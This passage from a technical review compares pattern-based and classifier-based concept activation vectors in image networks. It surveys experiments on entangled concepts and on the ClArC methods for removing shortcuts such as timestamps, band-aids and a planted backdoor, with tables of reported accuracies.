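Pahde and colleagues accept that filter-CAVs may be better for deciding whether an image contains a concept. They give the example of post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which score each image against a set of CAVs and then fit a linear classifier to those scores. That classifier can compensate for tilted vectors, but it needs scores that clearly separate images with the concept from those without it.

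### Everyday concepts

A timestamp added to random pictures is an unusually clean concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested CAVs for 148 kinds of everyday object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and computed each CAV from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without.

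They first tested how well a classifier can detect a concept without training on pictures of it. For "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier and ran it on more pictures without horses until it had mistaken 50 of them for horses. They then trained a second classifier to tell those 50 pictures from other pictures without horses. On average over the 148 concepts, these second classifiers detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two weight vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

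The ordinary classifiers therefore seem to rely heavily on things that accompany the object, such as the road around a car. Some of the overlap may be legitimate, though, because the false positives for "dog" seemed to share features of living animals, which dogs also have.

Pattern-CAVs did slightly worse than classifier weights on most of the measures that the researchers then applied. These included accuracy on pictures with the background replaced by a random one, and the average cosine similarity between the CAVs of different concepts, which ideally would be low. The researchers also trained "segmentation" CAVs to match the object's outline.

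| CAV | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Overlap between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.206 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.336 |

The accuracy column measures detection, where Pahde and colleagues expect filter-CAVs to do best. Guessing gives 0.5, so neither of the first two methods was much use once the background changed, and they differed little. Segmentation CAVs overlapped most but performed best on random backgrounds, so overlap is not a reliable sign of a bad vector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had no matched pairs of pictures and did not measure distance from a true concept direction. In a TCAV test with "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the methods' results differed mostly by a small constant shift.

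As each training set grew from 10 to 250 pictures, the classifiers became more accurate but the pattern-CAVs did not. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 pictures of the concept, the one exception hardly changes the mean, whereas a classifier can move its boundary to account for it. This fits the earlier point that more pictures of the same kind do not remove the error from correlated features. The researchers recommend pattern-CAVs when examples are scarce and classifiers when they are plentiful.

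The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The Berlin group's inserted artifacts are nearly independent of the other features in the pictures, at least within the affected class, so those features mostly cancel out when the pattern-CAV is computed. Cars usually appear with roads, so the road features don't cancel out. Even with an inserted artifact, the pictures should all come from one class, as Delzer and Bender also note.

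Balancing the sets, as suggested earlier, can restore the independence. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recommends this even when the two concepts always occur together in the training data. The paper uses a family of vectors with one adjustable parameter, which moves the vector from the filter to the pattern and beyond. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, results improved steadily as the vector moved toward the pattern. However, a balanced set needs pictures that break the usual association, and an analyst may not have any.

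### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also responds to a second concept. They studied CAVs made from classifier weights, so the problem is not limited to pattern-CAVs. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, the only red shapes were triangles. In the third, "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar from each version to the next, and in the third they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

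This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and triangles. In the balanced version, only those two concepts had high scores at several layers. When all red shapes were triangles, "red" also had a high score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use colour. That is plausible but not certain, since a network could give red a little weight and still classify every image correctly. The FunnyBirds test lacked this kind of control, and nobody has reported one for pattern-CAVs.

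The choice of comparison pictures can affect both the accuracy of the concept classifiers and which concepts get similar vectors. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on ISIC2019 and computed CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for. With random comparison pictures, the concept classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate. With pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. For instance, "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with "irregular vascular structures".

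The researchers suspect this happened because both concepts shared a comparison set. Pattern-CAVs would be vulnerable to the same problem, because $\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{regular}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{absent}}$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{irregular}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{absent}}$ share the term $\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{absent}}$. Nicolson and colleagues decided they could not interpret the TCAV scores for these signs. They advise analysts to check that the similarities between CAVs make sense before relying on any score.

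### Making the vectors perpendicular

The Berlin group tried to correct entanglement after the fact. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their pattern-CAVs point in similar directions. The researchers computed the vectors for all the concepts together and added a penalty for overlap. If each row of the matrix $C$ is a CAV of length one, then $CC^\top$ lists the cosine similarities between them, and the new objective is

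$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term is the pattern regression. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. An analyst can also give extra weight to selected pairs of vectors.

The band-aid and ruler example shows how this can help. The true directions there were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pattern-CAV for "band-aid" was (1, 0.5). If half the pictures have band-aids, the pattern-CAV for "ruler" is about (0.5, 1), only 37 degrees from the first. Turning both vectors outwards by the same amount until they are perpendicular almost exactly restores the true directions. But this works because the true directions were perpendicular. If a network represents two concepts along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, making the vectors perpendicular leaves at least one of them more than 18 degrees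 from its true direction.

Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on VGG16 and ResNet18, using CelebA and a FunnyBirds dataset in which each beak type came with a particular tail type 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of fine-tuning, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly so, and separated images almost as well as before. In a test on CelebA with VGG16, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave the best balance between perpendicularity and separation, and much larger values ruined the separation. Among individual concepts, "pale skin" became easier to separate and "young" became harder.

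The researchers used separation as a stand-in for "directional correctness". This is an odd choice because the group's previous paper had shown that vectors can separate images better while pointing further from the concept. They did not compare the new vectors with true concept directions from matched pairs, although FunnyBirds would have allowed it.

Their tests of what the vectors do are more persuasive. In an image generator, moving along the original "necktie" vector also added moustaches and glasses to faces, while the adjusted vector added the tie and changed these other features much less. The researchers also trained a network to recognise blond hair from pictures with a planted shortcut, in which 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others had timestamps. They added white boxes to half of the timestamped pictures and 10% of the rest. They then subtracted the activations along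 the timestamp's CAV while the network ran.

Subtracting the original pattern-CAV improved accuracy slightly when every picture had a timestamp, but reduced it significantly on clean pictures because it also removed useful features. With the adjusted vector, the network did well on both. The original vector may have been a weak baseline, since it apparently came from pictures of both classes and so would have partly captured blond hair as well as the timestamp. Still, the lower accuracy on clean pictures counts against a suggestion by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues that pattern-CAVs may suit removing biases because they capture every feature correlated with the concept.

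## Using concept vectors to remove shortcuts

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) subtracts activations along an artifact's CAV, as in the timestamp experiment on CelebA. Anders and colleagues introduced it together with Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), and the Berlin group later added Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) and Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC). All four methods start from a trained network and an estimate of the artifact's direction, and an error in that estimate harms each somewhat differently.

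### Projecting the artifact out

P-ClArC inserts an extra step between two layers of the network. Let $\mathbf v$ be the artifact's CAV, scaled to length one, and let $\mathbf z^-$ be the average activations of clean images. For every image, the step replaces the activations $\mathbf a$ with

$$h(\mathbf a)=\mathbf a-\mathbf v\mathbf v^{\top}(\mathbf a-\mathbf z^-).$$

The product $\mathbf v^{\top}(\mathbf a-\mathbf z^-)$ measures how far the image lies from the clean average along the CAV, and the step subtracts that distance. All images then have the same position along the CAV, so later layers cannot use that position to tell them apart.

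For example, suppose that an artifact moves the activations by (1, 0), that a valid feature moves them by (0, 1), and that the clean average is (0, 0). With the correct CAV, (1, 0), the projection removes the artifact's effect and leaves the valid feature's effect unchanged. If the CAV is instead (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees off, the projection turns the artifact's effect into (0.36, 0.48), which has 60% of the original length. It also turns the valid feature's effect into (0.48, 0.64), which is weaker and points partly along the artifact direction. The later layers therefore receive some of the artifact signal even from clean images that have the valid feature.

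Projecting out a pattern-CAV at least gives the two sets used to compute it the same average, because their averages differ only along the CAV. After projecting out a filter-CAV, the averages generally still differ.

A-ClArC uses the same formula, but replaces $\mathbf z^-$ with the average of the artifact images, $\mathbf z^+$. This adds the artifact to every image. Because the network has learned to associate the artifact with one class, it would now assign most images to that class. The analyst therefore has to fine-tune the later layers until they ignore the artifact signal, which is now the same in every image. If the CAV is wrong, the same remnant of the artifact survives as in P-ClArC, because changing the reference point shifts all images equally. Fine-tuning can then make the later layers rely on this remnant, which still correlates with the label in the training data.

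P-ClArC can work without fine-tuning if the artifact occurs in only one class. When analysts fine-tune, they have to freeze the layers before the projection. Delzer and Bender point out that the network could otherwise learn to represent the artifact along a new direction that the projection does not remove.

### Penalising sensitivity

RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024, changes the network's weights instead of editing its activations. It fine-tunes the network with the loss

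$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\bigl(\nabla_{\mathbf a}\tilde f(\mathbf a)\cdot\mathbf v\bigr)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the square of the sensitivity that TCAV uses, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. An analyst can also restrict the penalty to certain classes, which is useful when a feature is a shortcut for one class but valid for another. For example, stripes are a shortcut to "horse" if they come from show-jumping hurdles, but they are a valid sign of a zebra.

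In the example above, a network that relies only on the valid feature has the gradient (0, 1). Its sensitivity along the correct CAV is zero, so it receives no penalty. Along the faulty CAV, its sensitivity is −0.6, which gives a penalty of 0.36. A network with the gradient (0.6, 0.8) receives no penalty under the faulty CAV, although the artifact still raises its score. Fine-tuning with the faulty CAV therefore favours the network that uses the artifact over the one that does not.

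Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC to compare the vectors. They corrected networks that had learned the brightness shortcut in the hand X-rays or the timestamp shortcut in ISIC2019, and also networks trained on ISIC2019 with its real band-aids. They measured accuracy on a clean test set and on a biased one, in which every image has the artifact. For the band-aids, they made the biased set by cutting band-aids out of photographs with automatically computed masks and pasting them onto clean images. (A CAV can provide such a mask: LRP can start from the activations' dot product with the CAV instead of from a class score, and so mark the pixels that produce the artifact signal. The group's *Ensuring medical AI safety* uses CAVs to find and localise artifacts.)

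The table gives accuracy on the biased test sets.

| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | Logistic regression | SVM | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, band-aid | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
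| ResNet50, band-aid | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Vision Transformer, brightness | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Vision Transformer, timestamp | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Vision Transformer, band-aid | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

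The pattern-CAV's advantage is largest on VGG16 with the timestamp. In that case, the share of LRP relevance that fell on the timestamp was 0.62 before correction, 0.55 after correction with the SVM vector, and 0.26 after correction with the pattern-CAV. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

Two results for the SVM match the kinds of damage in the example. On the X-rays, correcting VGG16 with the SVM vector lowered its accuracy on clean images from 0.78 to 0.69, so the network lost valid information. Correcting it with the pattern-CAV left that accuracy at 0.78. On the Vision Transformer, the SVM vector made the timestamp problem worse. Accuracy on the biased set fell from 0.67 to 0.61, and the share of relevance on the timestamp (measured with SHAP, another attribution method) rose from 0.15 to 0.22.

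Elsewhere the choice of vector matters less. On ResNet50, any of the three vectors in the table brings most of the improvement, and the pattern-CAV adds 0.02 to 0.04. Pahde and colleagues slightly overstate the results when they write that pattern-CAVs achieved the highest accuracy on the biased sets in the controlled settings. Logistic regression was marginally ahead on the Vision Transformer with brightness, and three vectors tied on EfficientNet-B0. The pattern-CAV's lead was statistically significant in four of the eight controlled cases.

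Accuracy could improve little on images with real band-aids, because even the uncorrected networks lost only 0.05 to 0.08 in accuracy when every image had one. On VGG16, the pattern-CAV still reduced the share of relevance on the band-aid from 0.51 to 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the SVM. It did not change this share on EfficientNet-B0 or the Vision Transformer.

The researchers also recomputed TCAV after the correction, using the true concept direction, and reported its distance from the neutral value of 0.5. This measure ignores the size of the sensitivities, and its results don't always match those of the other measures. For the timestamp on VGG16, the distance was 0.10 for both the pattern-CAV and the SVM and 0.07 for logistic regression, although the pattern-CAV gave by far the best accuracy.

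### Correcting only when needed

P-ClArC projects every image, including clean ones. This is harmless only if the clean images don't vary along the artifact direction, which requires the network to represent every other feature perpendicular to it. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that this assumption fails even with good vectors.

Lapuschkin's group planted a backdoor in a FunnyBirds dataset with two classes. They added a green box to a third of the training images of class 0 and relabeled those images as class 1, so the network learned to predict class 1 whenever it detected a box. They then computed CAVs for the box and compared them with the true direction from matched pairs. In a ResNet18, the pattern-CAV from ordinary training images had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the true direction, while the filter-CAV had only 0.04, which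 is almost perpendicular. Computing the vectors from matched pairs raised these figures to 0.82 and 0.10.

The researchers used the better pattern-CAV for the repair. P-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. The network represented the box much like the ordinary features of class 1, so removing the box's direction from clean images of class 1 often made the network classify them as class 0.

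Reactive ClArC runs the network once and applies the projection in a second pass only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, that a separate classifier detects the artifact, or both. In the ResNet18, projecting only when the classifier detected a box gave 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box.

This is the method's best result. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, P-ClArC failed to remove the backdoor at all, and the reactive versions restored accuracy on clean images mostly by leaving the networks unchanged. When both conditions were required, VGG16 correctly classified 27.3% of the images with a box, the same as before the correction.

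The results on ISIC2019 are more useful because its artifacts are real: band-aids, skin markings and light reflections. P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0% in ResNet18, and from 85.3% to 51.5% in EfficientNet-B0. Correcting only the images that met both conditions raised accuracy to 83.0% and 84.4%. But when the researchers pasted a reflection onto every test image, VGG16 did best with plain P-ClArC, at 56.8%, compared with 20.1% uncorrected and 27.4% with both conditions. Bareeva and colleagues explain that a faulty condition can leave the correction off when it is needed. Reactive correction also doesn't protect valid features in the images it projects.

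Researchers who remove concepts such as gender from language models face the same choice between filters and patterns. Bareeva and colleagues name two removal methods, INLP and LEACE, as candidates for reactive correction. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out its weight vector, then repeats with new classifiers. Bareeva and colleagues cite earlier work that found INLP can delete task-relevant features along with spurious ones. LEACE is closer to the pattern-CAV. For a yes/no concept, it uses a filter to measure how much of the concept an activation vector contains, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means. Activations with and without the concept then have the same average, and no linear classifier can detect the concept better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss such as that of logistic regression. This is because a linear classifier's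 average loss on each set is at least its loss at the set's average point, so always giving its answer for the shared average does at least as well. Nonlinear layers may still detect the concept from other differences between the sets.

### A test with eight images

Delzer and Bender, of Technische Universität Berlin, compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with other repair methods when data are scarce. They used five datasets, each with two classes and one shortcut:

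- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the shortcut
- **Smiling:** smiling or unsmiling faces from CelebA, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut
- **Blond:** blond or other hair in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut
- **Camelyon17:** tissue with or without breast cancer, with the colour cast of each hospital's images as the shortcut
- **Follicles:** the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut

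Each dataset came in two versions and had 1,000 images for training and validation, except Follicles, which had 1,507. In the symmetric version, the shortcut predicted the correct class for 98% of the images in each class. This left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut predicted the correct class for 98% of the images in one class and half of those in the other. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet18 on each version and reported the average of its accuracies on the four combinations of class and shortcut. A network that relied only on the shortcut in a symmetric dataset would score 50%.

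Correlations this strong make it even more important to take the images for a CAV from one class. In the symmetric Smiling dataset, 98% of the faces with a bold watermark are smiling, compared with 2% of the others. A pattern-CAV computed from all the images would therefore be about $\mathbf h+0.96\,\mathbf g$, where $\mathbf h$ is the watermark's effect on the activations and $\mathbf g$ is that of a smile. Projecting it out would remove much of the smile too. Using a single class cancels $\mathbf g$ but leaves a much smaller sample, with only eight images on one side, so the standard error for each neuron is about 0.36 times its standard deviation. The evenly split class in an asymmetric dataset is a better source because it has 200 training images of each kind.

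The main competitor was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which uses no CAVs. It edits each image just enough to change the network's answer and asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the network was relying on something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. For instance, if fading the watermark on a picture of a smiling face changes the network's answer to "not smiling", CFKD adds the picture with the faded watermark to the training data, labelled "smiling".

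The table shows average group accuracy in percent. In the last two columns, the shortcut labels came from SpRAy, the group's heatmap-clustering method, instead of from the datasets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 76.1 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 76.2 | 90.4 |
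| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | – | – |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | – | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | – | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | – | – |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 78.3 | 68.8 |

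With correct labels, P-ClArC improved every network, and RR-ClArC improved all but one, usually by more than P-ClArC did. CFKD scored highest in six of the nine cases. Delzer and Bender attribute its consistency to the new images, which fill the nearly empty groups, whereas the other methods rely on the few examples already there. CFKD also needs no labels for the shortcut. However, it had the advantage of a teacher network trained on an unbiased version of the same data, which the researchers used in place of a human expert. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. CFKD required the most computation of the methods tested. It made no difference on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, and the researchers could not determine why.

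The study provides only indirect evidence about pattern-CAVs. Delzer and Bender treated the type of CAV as a setting to tune, choosing between the SVM vector and the pattern-CAV by accuracy on the validation images. They report that pattern-CAVs usually did better with P-ClArC, but they name the type they selected only for Follicles. There they selected an SVM vector, which scored 76.6% on the test images. A pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have scored 81.1%.

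Choosing settings this way was unreliable on all the datasets with two validation images per minority group. One of these images changes its group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5, so a poor configuration could be chosen by luck. This affected RR-ClArC most, because it has more settings and small changes to them could alter its results drastically. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical.

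### Labels from SpRAy

Analysts rarely have labels for an unknown shortcut, so SpRAy's performance matters for the whole ClArC family. Delzer and Bender got usable labels from SpRAy for five of the nine dataset versions, and only Squares consistently gave accurate ones. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

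When SpRAy failed, it sometimes found a different pattern. It grouped Camelyon17 images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and Blond images by background colour. SpRAy also had difficulty with the watermark in Smiling, although its original success was finding a copyright tag. That tag was either present or absent, whereas every face in Smiling had a watermark that varied only in opacity. In one class of the symmetric version, only six of the 30 images SpRAy assigned to the minority group belonged there.

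P-ClArC still improved all five networks when it used SpRAy's labels. If the selected CAVs were patterns, the difference of means may help explain this. Suppose a share $r_+$ of the images labelled as having the artifact really have it, and a share $r_-$ of the others do too. If the labelling errors are unrelated to other features, the expected pattern-CAV is $(r_+-r_-)\,\mathbf h$, which is shorter than $\mathbf h$ but has the same direction. The shorter length doesn't matter in itself, because P-ClArC rescales the vector to length one. With the Smiling labels, however, $r_+$ is 0.20 and $r_-$ is about 0.01, so the signal shrinks to about a fifth while the sampling noise does not. Errors like those in Camelyon17 are more harmful, because they correlate with another feature of the images and would turn the vector toward it.

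RR-ClArC was less robust, and on Follicles it lowered the network's score from 72.5% to 68.8%. On Smiling, its score dropped from 68.7% to 57.0% because the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a worse configuration, not because of the vector. One of the 20 configurations with the best validation scores would have done about as well on the test images as the best one with true labels.
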